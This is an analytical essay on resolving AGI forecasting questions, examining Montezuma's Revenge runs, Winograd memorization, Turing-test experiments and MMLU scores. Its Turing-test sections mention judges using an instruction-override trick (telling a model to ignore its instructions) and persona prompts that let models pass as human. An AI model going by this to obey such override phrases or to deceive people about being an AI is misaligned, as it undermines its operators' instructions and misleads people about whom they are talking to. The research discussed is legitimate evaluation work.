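Success in advanced mathematics is weak evidence of whether a model has memorized pronoun questions, so the Winograd component needs separate evidence. Gevers and colleagues searched the public training data of two families of open models for the WinoGrande validation questions. They found none in one family's data and 22 in the other's, mostly in academic papers that had quoted them as examples. The models trained on the data containing those 22 questions did not do significantly better on them than on the rest.

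The same researchers also reworded the validation questions, and all ten of the main models they tested did worse. Llama 2 70B, the best of them, fell from 78% to 70%. Memorization probably wasn't the main cause, since scores also fell for models whose training data contained none of the questions. Part of the drop may come from a change in scoring, because the researchers measured the probability of different words in the reworded sentences. On a sample of the original Winograd sentences, which are common in training data, Llama 2 70B fell much further, from 88% to 66%. These are fairly old open models, and the best current models may handle rewording far better.

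A resolver who still suspected memorization could commission new sentences. Davis found that he could write about three schemas an hour, so 100 would take roughly a working week. A system with a true accuracy of 90% could easily score from 84% to 96% on a set that small. The new sentences would expose a system that had mainly memorized the old ones, but they could not reliably distinguish a true accuracy of 89% from one of 91%.

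## Checking the Montezuma's Revenge test

The video game is harder to judge than the two written tests, because the criteria restrict how a system learns and plays as well as setting what it must achieve. Mollick counted it as the only one of the four tests not yet passed. On a Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

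### The game and its 24 rooms

Robert Jaeger designed *Montezuma's Revenge*, and Parker Brothers published it in 1984. The player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through an underground pyramid, climbing ladders, jumping over hazards and collecting keys that open doors. AI researchers run the Atari 2600 version in an emulator, a program that imitates the console on a modern computer. This version has three levels of 24 rooms each, according to *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), so "all 24 rooms" in the criteria seems to mean the rooms of one level.

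The criteria call Montezuma's Revenge "the classic Atari game" without naming a machine, but an encyclopedia entry, *Montezuma's Revenge (video game)*, lists versions for three Atari machines and several others. These versions differ. TASVideos' *Montezuma's Revenge*, for instance, describes nine pyramids on the Commodore 64. A resolver should first check that the system played the Atari 2600 version, since that is the one with 24 rooms per level.

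### Why early programs scored nothing

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries actions, and training makes those followed by points more likely, so the program first has to score some points by chance. That happens quickly in *Breakout*, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player earns nothing until they reach a key, which requires getting past several platforms and a moving skull. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that walking off a platform or touching the skull is fatal.

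The chance of succeeding by luck falls exponentially with the number of choices that must go right. If a route needs ten correct choices in a row and a random player gets each one right a quarter of the time, about one attempt in a million will succeed. For Montezuma's Revenge, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) estimates that random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps. Programs usually choose an action every four frames, or 15 times a second, so this would be about one reward every nine hours of play.

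DQN, the DeepMind program that made Atari games a standard test in 2015, still scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), a version of DQN received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, which gave it something to learn from even when it had no points. The bonus was roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is an estimate of how often the program had seen similar screens. After 50 million frames, the program had visited 15 rooms with the bonus and two without it.

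In 2018 OpenAI used another kind of curiosity bonus, called random network distillation (RND), and its program sometimes found all 24 rooms of the first level. So an AI had already explored the whole map when Aguirre wrote the weak question in January 2020, but it had needed far more than 100 hours of play.

### Why high scores did not settle it

The Atari 2600 shows 60 frames a second, so 100 hours of play is 100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21.6 million frames. The criteria require the "equivalent" of less than 100 hours, which matters because researchers can run many copies of the game at once, each much faster than a real console. For example, *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* reports a program that still scored 0 after 72 hours of training. In that time it trained on more than 200 million frames, over nine times the limit.

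The table shows how long some well-known agents trained, converted to hours of play. OPIQ, another program with a curiosity bonus, comes from *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020).

| Agent | Frames | Hours of play | Result in *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question's limit | 21.6 million | 100 | All 24 rooms required |
| DQN with curiosity bonus (2016) | 50 million | 231 | 15 rooms |
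| OPIQ (2020) | 50 million | 231 | 12 rooms |
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 926 | Score of 0 |
| RND (2018) | About 2 billion or more | About 9,000 or more | Sometimes all 24 rooms |
| Go-Explore (2019) | Over 1 billion | Over 4,600 | About 43,800 points |
| Agent57 (2020) | Up to 78 billion per game | Up to 361,000 | About 9,350 points |

Agent57 was DeepMind's first program to beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection. It needed 78 billion frames for the game it took longest to master, and it may have needed far fewer for *Montezuma's Revenge*. But even a hundredth of that number would be about 3,600 hours of play.

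Besides using too many frames, Go-Explore, from Uber's AI laboratory, relied on restoring saved games. The criteria require "standard controls", which don't include restoring a game because the Atari 2600 has no way to save one. Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the emulator to that exact moment, plays on at random and adds any new situations to the archive. It can therefore try the eleventh room again and again without having to survive the first ten each time. A later variant learned to play its way back to old situations instead, but still used billions of frames.

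A more recent method, from *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026), also depends on saved states. It runs a group of simulated players at once. When one dies, the program replaces it with a copy of the player that has the most points, breaking ties in favour of the player in the least familiar situation. Mhammedi and Cohan report the best results so far on *Montezuma's Revenge* without knowledge specific to the game. Their search needs about a tenth as much play as programs driven by curiosity bonuses, but a tenth of RND's two billion frames would still be nine times the limit.

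In both methods, a second phase trains a network to reproduce the successful routes. The network practises the end of a route first, then starts progressively earlier. The finished program can play without restoring saved games, but it relied on them during training, which the criteria also cover.

These agents were also built for one purpose. DeepMind trained a separate copy of Agent57 for each game, and no copy could take an SAT exam or explain its moves. An agent like this would therefore have failed the weak question as a whole, even if it had learned the game within 100 hours.

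Points are also an imperfect measure of exploration. In *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020), a new program visited only slightly more rooms than RND but scored more points. Forecasters on a separate Metaculus question, *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), predicted the best score by February 2023 without knowledge specific to the game. Their median forecast was about 1.08 million points, but the answer was 43,791, Go-Explore's published average. Apparently nobody had beaten it in two years. Researchers may have found the problem too hard or lost interest in it, and a forecaster has to allow for both.

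### The GPT-6 Astra run

Unlike the specialised agents, general-purpose models know a great deal before they start to play, but they have been bad at following fast movement on a screen. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo et al., 2026) tested models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 Atari games. The models often misjudged which way objects were moving, and some got stuck repeating the same sequence of moves whatever appeared on the screen. Agents trained on a single game were available for 16 of the games and came first in 14. *Montezuma's Revenge* was not among the 20, probably because each run lasted only 30 seconds and the researchers avoided games that gave too little feedback to learn from in that time.

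*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that a general model had satisfied the component's "original intention" even earlier. The model was Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. The post's evidence is that Operator won a simplified game with one ladder and a grappling hook, but it won only after its user told it to keep pressing "up". That is very far from exploring 24 rooms, and the post concedes that Operator's vision and motor control were not good enough for the real game.

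GPT-6 Astra did much better. Joey Krug, a co-founder of the prediction market Augur, had it play *Montezuma's Revenge* in September 2026 and reported that it got through level 3. Krug said that the model often paused the game to think, and he was unsure whether the run met the detailed criteria. The weak question was still open on Metaculus in late October.

The criteria don't specify a level, though. It is unclear how many rooms Astra visited, how many hours it played and what it got from its harness, the software that feeds a model inputs, carries out its actions and stores its notes. A resolver would have to get these details from Krug or repeat the run.

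Whether the run passes the test could depend on the harness alone. Also in September, an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra complete *Portal*, a 3D puzzle game. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, that harness gave the model screenshots and information about the character's position. If Krug's harness read Panama Joe's coordinates from the game's memory, the run was not based on "just visual inputs". If it restored a saved game whenever Joe died, it went beyond the standard controls. Notes the model wrote for itself seem acceptable, since a human player could keep notes too. Whether a model and its harness count as one system is a separate issue.

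CozyBlaze's run is also a good example of documentation. The recordings cover all of its roughly 24 hours, including pauses, and the published details include the number of tool calls (3,336) and how the harness worked. A resolver could answer most of their questions from a similar record of a *Montezuma's Revenge* run.

### Does paused time count?

The limit of "100 hours of real-time play" could restrict only how much gameplay the system receives. It would then get 21.6 million frames, with no limit on the time it takes between them. But "real-time" could also mean that the system has to keep up with the game, as a person does.

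Clock time can be much longer than playing time. The recordings of the *Portal* run last about 24 hours, but an edited video without the pauses lasts about two. At that ratio, 100 hours of clock time would include only about eight hours of play.

A supporter of the stricter reading could point out that the Atari 2600 has no pause button, so pausing is not a standard control. Pausing also makes the game easier. In *Assault*, an AtariBench game, an enemy shot can hit the player about a fifth of a second after it appears. A model that can pause at such moments needs to plan well but doesn't need quick reactions.

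The more lenient reading fits better with how researchers use Atari games. Their standard emulator advances the game only when the program sends an action, so the game has always waited for the player. DQN took milliseconds to choose an action and a large language model might take a minute, but researchers never counted this time as play. The word "equivalent" also suggests that Aguirre wanted to limit the amount of experience, whatever the computer's speed. Pauses should therefore probably not disqualify a run. Even a resolver who counted them towards the limit could accept a run that took less than 100 hours in total.

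### Does prior knowledge count as learning?

*Montezuma's Revenge* is more than 40 years old, and the web has maps, walkthroughs and many research papers that describe its rooms. GPT-6 Astra was very probably trained on some of them, so it may have learned where to find the first key before it was shown the screen.

The criteria require a system to "learn" the game "based on just visual inputs and standard controls". Read literally, this excludes knowledge from a written walkthrough, which is not a visual input from the game. The time limit also seems less meaningful if a system can start with knowledge from thousands of hours of other people's play.

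On the other hand, Aguirre originally restricted training data in the SAT component, but the *Montezuma's Revenge* component has no such restriction. The phrase about visual inputs could mean only that the system must play from the screen, without reading the game's memory. A person who had read a magazine guide in 1984 would still have had to learn the timing of the jumps, and most people would call that learning the game.

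Both readings are reasonable, and the wording does not settle which is right. A resolver could at least find out how much the issue matters by reading the model's reasoning during the run. If Astra predicted what was in rooms it had not yet entered, it was relying on prior knowledge. Programmers could also alter the game's map and see whether the model still found its way. Success on the altered map would be good evidence that it can learn from the screen, although the criteria don't require this.

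### Do three levels include all 24 rooms?

A player can finish a level without seeing all of it. The rooms form a pyramid with rows of three, five, seven and nine. Joe starts in the middle of the top row, and the level ends in the treasure room at the bottom left. If every wall were open, the shortest path would pass through only eight rooms. Locked doors and the search for keys make the real route longer, but the player still doesn't have to enter every room. Bugs can also shorten a route. In a TASVideos speedrun of another version of the game, the player skips most of each temple by making Joe climb through the air.

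Astra had three chances to find each part of the pyramid, and it may well have entered every room while looking for keys. But if it missed a few rooms on level 1 and found their counterparts on level 2, a resolver would have to decide whether those counted. The most natural reading of "all 24 rooms" is that the system must explore every room on a single level.

This is easy to check. The game stores the number of the current room, from 0 to 23, in a single byte of memory, and *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* used that byte to map where its agents had been. The harness can record the byte without showing it to the model. For a past run, someone could watch a complete video and tick off the rooms on a map.

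### The verdict in December 2026

Under a strict reading, the Astra run fails. The model stopped a game that has no pause button, and it probably knew a lot about the pyramid in advance. A strict resolver would want a system that plays at full speed and has never read about the game, but excluding systems that have read about it would rule out nearly any model trained on the web.

Under a lenient reading, the pauses and prior knowledge don't matter, and the run could meet the component. It would still need evidence that Astra visited all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the normal controls. Krug's report is not enough, because the criteria accept a confident statement only from a system's developers and require a demonstration from anyone else. OpenAI could make such a statement about Astra, or someone could repeat the run, tell the model to explore every room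 and publish the room log. A model that can get through three levels would probably succeed.

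## Checking the Turing tests

Mollick also counted the weak question's Turing test as passed. That claim is harder to check than an SAT score, because the criteria set no pass mark of their own and require only reliable success in a test of "the type that would win" the Loebner silver medal. The strong question's Turing test has clearer conditions, but no well-known experiment has met them.

### The Loebner Prize and its silver medal

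The mathematician Alan Turing described the test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to pass as the human. Turing adapted this from a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether judges would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's place. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the pass mark many people remember, 30% of judges fooled after five minutes, comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines in around 2000.

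In 1990 Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, agreed to fund a yearly Turing test contest. *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* (Powers, 1998) describes its three medals. The bronze, initially worth $2,000, went to the best program each year, however poor it was. The silver, worth $25,000, was for the first program to pass an ordinary typed Turing test. The gold, worth $100,000, also required sound and vision, and the International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that a winner would have to look and sound like a person. The weak question uses the silver standard, while the strong question's mixture of text, images and audio is closer to the gold.

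The rules changed a lot over the years. For the first contest, the organizers limited the topic and tone of the conversations to give the computers "a fighting chance", according to Stuart Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. From 1995, judges could talk about anything. They had at least 20 minutes with each pair of human and program from 2004 to 2007, five minutes in 2008 and 2009, and 25 minutes from 2010.

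The Loebner Prize (2005) announced that its 2006 final would have four judges, four programs and four human participants. Each judge would talk to every program, each time alongside a different human, for 27 minutes per pair. The judges would then have 20 minutes to reread their conversations and divide 100 points between the two partners in each pair, with no ties allowed. A program would win the silver medal if at least two of the four judges gave it more points than the human paired with it.

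Other accounts give a different threshold. A judge from the 2014 contest wrote in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?* that a program had to convince three of the four judges. The difference matters with so few judges. Each judge would have a 50% chance of choosing a perfect imitator over the human, so the program would win silver 69% of the time if it needed two judges, but only 31% of the time if it needed three. A much weaker program, with a 25% chance of fooling each judge, would still win 26% of the time under the two-judge rule. A single win would therefore be poor evidence, which may be why the weak question requires a system that can pass "reliably".

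The programs were far from winning. In the 2018 selection round, organizers asked each program a fixed list of questions and scored the answers. When asked if it consented to a recording of the conversation, a program called Aidan replied "really, tell me more" and scored zero for that answer (Martin, 2018, *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts*).

That was the last contest in the traditional format. In September 2019 the AISB, the British society that had run the prize since 2014, made it part of a public event in Swansea with 17 chatbots (AISB, 2019). Visitors knew they were talking to machines, and there were no human competitors, so a program could not have passed a Turing test there. The prize had ended by 2020, which left some other Metaculus questions about the Loebner medal without an answer, but the weak question requires only a test of the same type.

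### How Metaculus reads "the type"

In a published interpretation of the phrase, Metaculus administrators understood the silver standard as "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges", and ruled out judges with little or no knowledge of the field. They reasoned that judges in past contests had asked the programs Winograd schema questions, which someone who knew nothing about AI would be unlikely to think of.

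This is a sensible reading, but the actual panels were mixed. The judges in 2007 were professors of computer science, philosophy and psychology and a lecturer in English. In 2014 they included two computer scientists and James May, a television presenter. The administrators also left several details open, including how long the test must last, how many judges it needs and how much the judges must know. A resolver who wanted to stay close to the contest's practice in its last decade would probably choose 25-minute conversations and at least four judges, most of them with some experience of chatbots.

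### Harder versions of the test

One success is enough in the strong question's two-hour test, as long as Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed. That judgment matters because the criteria don't specify how many judges to use. If a developer could use a single judge and try repeatedly, a system with a 10% chance of fooling the judge each time would probably succeed within seven attempts. Administrators should therefore ask how many tests the developer ran, including unpublished ones.

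Barnett's 2022 question, on a "long, informed, adversarial" test, is much more exact. The conversation must last at least two hours, and the judges and human participants must all be experts who do their best to make the AI fail. The AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

With five human participants, 20% is one person, so a judge counts in the AI's favour if they rate it above at least one of the five. With ten judges, the AI passes if at least five of them do so.

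This is a lenient pass mark. Judges who were guessing would put the AI last one time in six, so a perfect imitator would almost certainly pass. Even if each judge had a 40% chance of putting the AI last, more than twice the rate from guessing, the AI would still pass about 83% of the time. The threshold also depends on how many humans take part. With six, the AI has to beat two of them, because 20% of six is more than one. With one, half the judges have to rank the AI above that person, as in the Loebner Prize.

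The difficulty comes from the expert participants and the two hours of conversation. In October 2025 Metaculus showed a median date of 10 May 2029 for this question.

A much older bet, between the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, also depends on a Turing test. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass one by 2029, and Kapor bet against it. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet, and the proceeds go to a charity of the winner's choice. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Only a test held under those rules can settle the bet, so a university's experiment or a company's announcement would not count.

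Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters about this bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In October 2025, they gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. On the same date, forecasters gave an AI only a little more than a 50% chance of passing Barnett's own test before 2030. They may have considered the bet's test easier, but the two groups of forecasters also differed, and three times as many people forecast on the bet.

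### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The best evidence that AI can pass a standard Turing test is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026), who first reported their results in 2025.

Each judge saw a split screen with two chats, one with a person and the other with an AI. After up to five minutes, the judge decided which was the human, gave a confidence level and explained the choice. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the AI's replies so they would not arrive suspiciously fast. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research studies. Each person acted as the judge in four rounds and as the human witness in four others. This produced 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages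 in 4.2 minutes.

Jones and Bergen tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with two sets of instructions. The shorter version told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also included information the human participants would have, such as recent news and how much the study paid. The longer version added a persona for the model to play, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

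For comparison, the researchers included GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules, often turning the user's statements back into questions. They later repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and conversations that always lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead.

The table shows how often judges mistook the AI for the human. If they could not tell the two apart, the figure would be about 50%.

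| AI witness | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | Not tested |
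| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona in 73% of its games and Llama with the persona in 56%.

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if judges do not pick out the human significantly more often than chance. Judges who are careless or guess would therefore let any program pass. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and the judges usually recognized it as the machine. GPT-4.5's result is also too high to be explained by guessing, which would have given about 50%.

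One objection is that a score of 73% shows the judges could tell the machine and the human apart but mislabeled them. Jones and Bergen reply that if two humans competed, judges might also consistently prefer the one with the more natural manner, and nobody would conclude that the other was a machine.

These scores would be good enough for the Loebner silver medal if its judges were no better at spotting machines than Prolific workers. A model with a 73% chance of convincing each of four judges would convince at least two of them 94% of the time and at least three 70% of the time. At GPT-5's 59% in the longer conversations, those probabilities would be 81% and 46%. But experienced judges might do much better than Prolific workers, in which case these figures would be far too high.

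### Which conditions the studies meet

Other researchers have tried different versions of the Turing test. In September 2026, *Cultural Competence in Context* reported that a language model had passed one in Finnish. The researchers had expected Finnish judges to be harder to fool than Americans, because models see much less Finnish than English in training. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put people and language models in anonymous groups of four and asked everyone, including the models, to identify the humans. Both people and models sometimes misidentified the others in their group.

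In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. Only one of their six tasks was conversation. The others included writing image captions and estimating colours.

The test that comes closest to the gold medal's sound and vision requirement was run by Tavus, an American company that sells AI video calls. According to 上观新闻's *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026), a Chinese news report, 26 of 54 people (48%) took the company's new model for a real person after a one-minute call, compared with 2.4% for its previous system. One minute leaves little time for difficult questions, and Tavus was testing its own product.

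| Test | Length | Judges | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question, as administrators read it | Not stated (25 minutes in the contest's last years) | Reasonably well informed | Text |
| Strong question | 2 hours | Told to expose the machine | Text, images and audio |
| Barnett's 2022 question | At least 2 hours | Experts on AI | Any that allows natural language |
| Jones and Bergen | 5 or 15 minutes | Students and Prolific workers | Text |
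| Di Maio and colleagues | 3 minutes | 17 people and 19 language models | Text, in groups |
| Tavus | 1 minute | 54 people | Live video |

Jones and Bergen's experiment meets several of the weak question's conditions. Judges compared a human directly with a machine by text, and GPT-4.5 convinced more than half of them over hundreds of games. The conversations lasted five minutes, as Loebner conversations did in 2008 and 2009, and those in the repeat experiment lasted three times as long.

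The main doubt is whether the judges were "reasonably well informed". A supporter of the result could argue that an undergraduate who uses chatbots every day knows more about them than some Loebner judges did, but few of the participants used such knowledge. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. On the administrators' reading, the experiment probably doesn't meet the criterion, and Mollick's claim that AI has passed this component is premature.

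The experiment is much further from satisfying the strong question. Its longest conversations lasted an eighth of the required time, used only text and did not require difficult questions. It also doesn't satisfy Barnett's 2022 question, which requires experts on both sides. In May 2026 Jones and Bergen still listed tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, as future work.

Closing the weak question's gap would take fairly little work. The 2006 Loebner final needed only four judges, four humans and seven half-hour rounds. Someone could run the same schedule with current models and judges who study such models, then repeat it a few times to show that the result is reliable.

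### Can judges learn to spot the machine?

Some forecasters consider the Turing test the hardest part of the weak bundle because it is the only part with an opponent. An exam has fixed questions, so a model's weakness matters only if one of them exposes it. A judge who notices a weakness can spend the rest of the conversation on it and tell other judges about it. To pass, a developer would then have to fix nearly every weakness a clever person might find.

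Some evidence suggests that judges with relevant knowledge or experience are better at detecting AI. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), an earlier study by the same two researchers, found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at it. *Cultural Competence in Context* describes a test in which rock climbers found that a language model knew the facts and slang of their sport but could not talk convincingly about the physical side of climbing, which is hard to learn from reading.

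In the newer experiment, judges did best when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words, or used a common trick to override the model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few judges did either. These tactics may have worked because they put the models in unfamiliar situations, or the people who thought of them may have been better judges anyway.

In the newer experiment, however, knowledge of language models did not predict accuracy in any of the three groups. Practice helped the Prolific workers in the five-minute games, but it did not help the students. Most students chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student, even though they had local knowledge to draw on, such as where to eat lunch on campus.

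Extra time made at most a modest difference. Llama with the persona was the only language model in both Prolific experiments, and its score fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in 15-minute ones. ELIZA's score fell from 27% to 17%. Each drop could be due to chance, but both are what one would expect if longer conversations help judges.

None of this shows how well a model would do against experts in a two-hour test. The participants who knew a lot about language models were volunteers who had only a few minutes, and nobody had trained them to detect AI. At the pace of the 15-minute games, a two-hour conversation would contain about 180 messages. A judge would have time to return to an earlier answer, ask for a photograph or recording, and check whether the details of an invented life were consistent. The persona that worked well for five minutes might also become a disadvantage, since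 a judge could question a supposed student at length about courses, friends and lecturers.

However, the machines may improve along with the judges, since developers can read the transcripts of failed tests and train the next model on them. GPT-4.5 was an old model by late 2026, and a test with a newer one might go very differently.

### Does a refusal give the machine away?

Companies train their public models to decline certain requests, such as requests for ethnic insults or instructions for making a weapon. A judge who knows this can make one of these requests. If one partner swears or makes a tasteless joke and the other politely declines, the judge has a strong clue about which is the model. A model that does everything else very well could still fail for this reason, so on this view the Turing test component partly measures how a developer has chosen to restrict its model.

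Jones and Bergen's results suggest that manners do influence judges. Some judges decided that ELIZA was human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Judges who relied on how directly a witness answered questions were also among the most accurate, so dodging questions probably does make a model easier to identify.

Many people would also refuse to type a slur for a stranger, especially in a university study. The Loebner Prize organizers warned human participants that the conversations would be published and that they would be held responsible for what they wrote, which gave them a good reason to refuse. The way a model refuses is more likely to expose it than the refusal itself. A person might write "lol no", while an AI assistant tends to explain carefully and offer to help with something else.

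Instructions can change that style, and the persona prompt evidently changed it enough for short conversations. Asking for taboo remarks was not a reliable way to tell the models from humans. Prolific workers were more likely than students to try it, yet they mistook the models for humans more often. This is only indirect evidence, because the students were more accurate with almost every tactic.

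A developer could also train a special version with fewer restrictions. Jones and Bergen think such training could replace the persona prompt without changing what the result means. But it creates a difficulty for a bundled question, because the version that passes the Turing test must also pass all the other tests.

The objection is strongest against the two-hour tests, because an expert judge would know many requests that models typically refuse and would have time to try them all. Developers may also be unwilling to help. Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, and a company trying to make its models honest may not want to advertise how well they can impersonate people. Forecasters have to allow for this, because the criteria make no exception for a system that could pass but whose developer won't let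 it.

The test is still fair in one sense, because the component requires a model to imitate a human, and a model that a judge exposes through its refusals has failed to do that. But this failure isn't good evidence that the model lacks ability.

### Does imitation measure ability?

The scores in Jones and Bergen's experiment make it hard to use the test as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o could write programs and answer university-level questions, but it did no better than ELIZA, which follows simple rules. GPT-4.5's score roughly doubled, from 36% to 73%, when its instructions described a character to play, though the description did not make it any more intelligent.

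Ability can even be a disadvantage in a Turing test. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the Loebner bronze five times, gave the example of a judge asking for the population of Norway. An exact answer is useful but suspicious, and "no idea" sounds much more human. The verdicts of Jones and Bergen's judges were among the most accurate when they picked a witness as the human for not knowing something an AI would know.

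Turing expected judges to ask about mathematics, chess and poetry, so a machine would need broad abilities to answer them. In 1950 computers could already do sums quickly, but chess and poetry were beyond them. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", because computers already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people.

Jones and Bergen nevertheless defend the test against the charge that the models won with cheap tricks. A model can lose for a superficial reason, such as formal punctuation, but slang and typing errors are not enough to win. To pass, it must be judged the human at least half the time against a real person who is also trying to seem human. They see the test as useful evidence alongside ordinary benchmarks because judges can ask anything, so a model cannot prepare by memorizing the answers. Some judges chose ELIZA because it did not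 behave like the AI systems they knew, not because they thought it was clever.

Others want to stop comparing AI with people in this way. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes an August 2026 article in *Science* that calls for a fundamental rethink of how researchers evaluate AI. According to the article, researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but the focus on human-like intelligence still shapes how people talk about AGI.

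The defence is convincing for social ability. A model competing with a human in conversation has to follow jokes, notice changes of mood and avoid contradicting itself, and few exams test any of these. The defence is much less convincing for reasoning, because most judges in the experiments hardly tested reasoning. The strong question's instruction to ask difficult questions would help, since a machine that could not reason would soon struggle to answer them. But to pass as human, an AI that can prove new theorems would also have to hesitate over school algebra, make believable mistakes and say it was bored after an hour, none of which would make it more capable.

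## Checking the knowledge and coding tests

The strong question also has two written components, the MMLU knowledge test and the APPS coding test. Systems had scored above 90% on MMLU by June 2024. No laboratory appears to have published a qualifying score on APPS, although leading models now do programming work far harder than anything in it. Both tests contain errors that can cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

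### What MMLU asks

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of 15,908 questions that students collected from free online sources, including practice papers for the American medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, which the paper calls tasks. Some fields appear at more than one level, such as "high school psychology" and "professional psychology". In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a "no salesmen" sign and is injured by explosives buried in the driveway, and the solver must decide whether he can recover damages.

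Every question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using 95th-percentile scores on the real exams where they existed and educated guesses for the rest. To reach the 90% pass mark, one system would therefore have to match a very strong candidate in every field. GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall, with subject scores ranging from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry.

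The criteria require "at least 90% mean accuracy across all tasks". This mean could either count every question equally or average the scores for the 57 subjects. The results can differ because the subjects vary in size. Professional law has 1,534 of the roughly 14,000 test questions, while several subjects have 100. Law therefore makes up 11% of a mean over questions but less than 2% of a mean over subjects.

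Suppose a system scores 75% on the professional law task and 91% on each of the other 56 tasks. It fails if the mean is taken over questions (89.3%) but passes if it is taken over tasks (90.7%). Hendrycks and colleagues weighted their published averages by the number of questions, but "across all tasks" fits a mean over tasks better. A resolver should ask for the 57 separate scores, from which anyone can calculate both means.

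### The first scores above 90%

In March 2024, Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* reported that Claude 3 Opus, the company's best model, scored 86.8% when the prompt contained five worked examples, and 88.2% when the model also reasoned step by step before answering. Three months later, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reported 88.7% and 90.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same two methods. The 90.4% is the first clear pass by an ordinary method. Google had announced 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, but it had sampled 32 answers to each question. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with five worked examples and without that sampling.

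Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only with step-by-step reasoning, which the criteria allow because they don't restrict the method. Anthropic did not state which mean it used, and the model's 0.4-point margin is smaller than the gap between the two means in the example above. A strict resolver might therefore hesitate to count this model as passing. Developers have since released much stronger models, so there is little reason to doubt that current systems can pass.

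### How many of the answers are wrong

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each subject. The experts looked for each question's original source and decided whether the question was clear, whether it had exactly one correct option, and whether the official answer key gave that option. The table shows their estimates for the whole test and their results for virology, the subject with the most errors.

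| Fault | All of MMLU | Virology |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 14% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 2% |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 4% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% | 4% |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | 33% |
| Any of these | 6.49% | 57% |

Most of these faults don't necessarily make a good solver lose the point, so the 6.49% isn't a limit on what any system can score, though people sometimes read it as one. Many law questions, for instance, leave out that they are about American law, but a well-read solver can guess that. An econometrics question refers to a missing "equation 16", but the options may still give enough of a hint. Only a wrong answer key guarantees that a correct answer loses the point. If wrong keys were the only problem, a perfect solver would score about 98.6% averaged over questions, or 98.1% averaged over tasks, so the 90% mark is still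 within reach.

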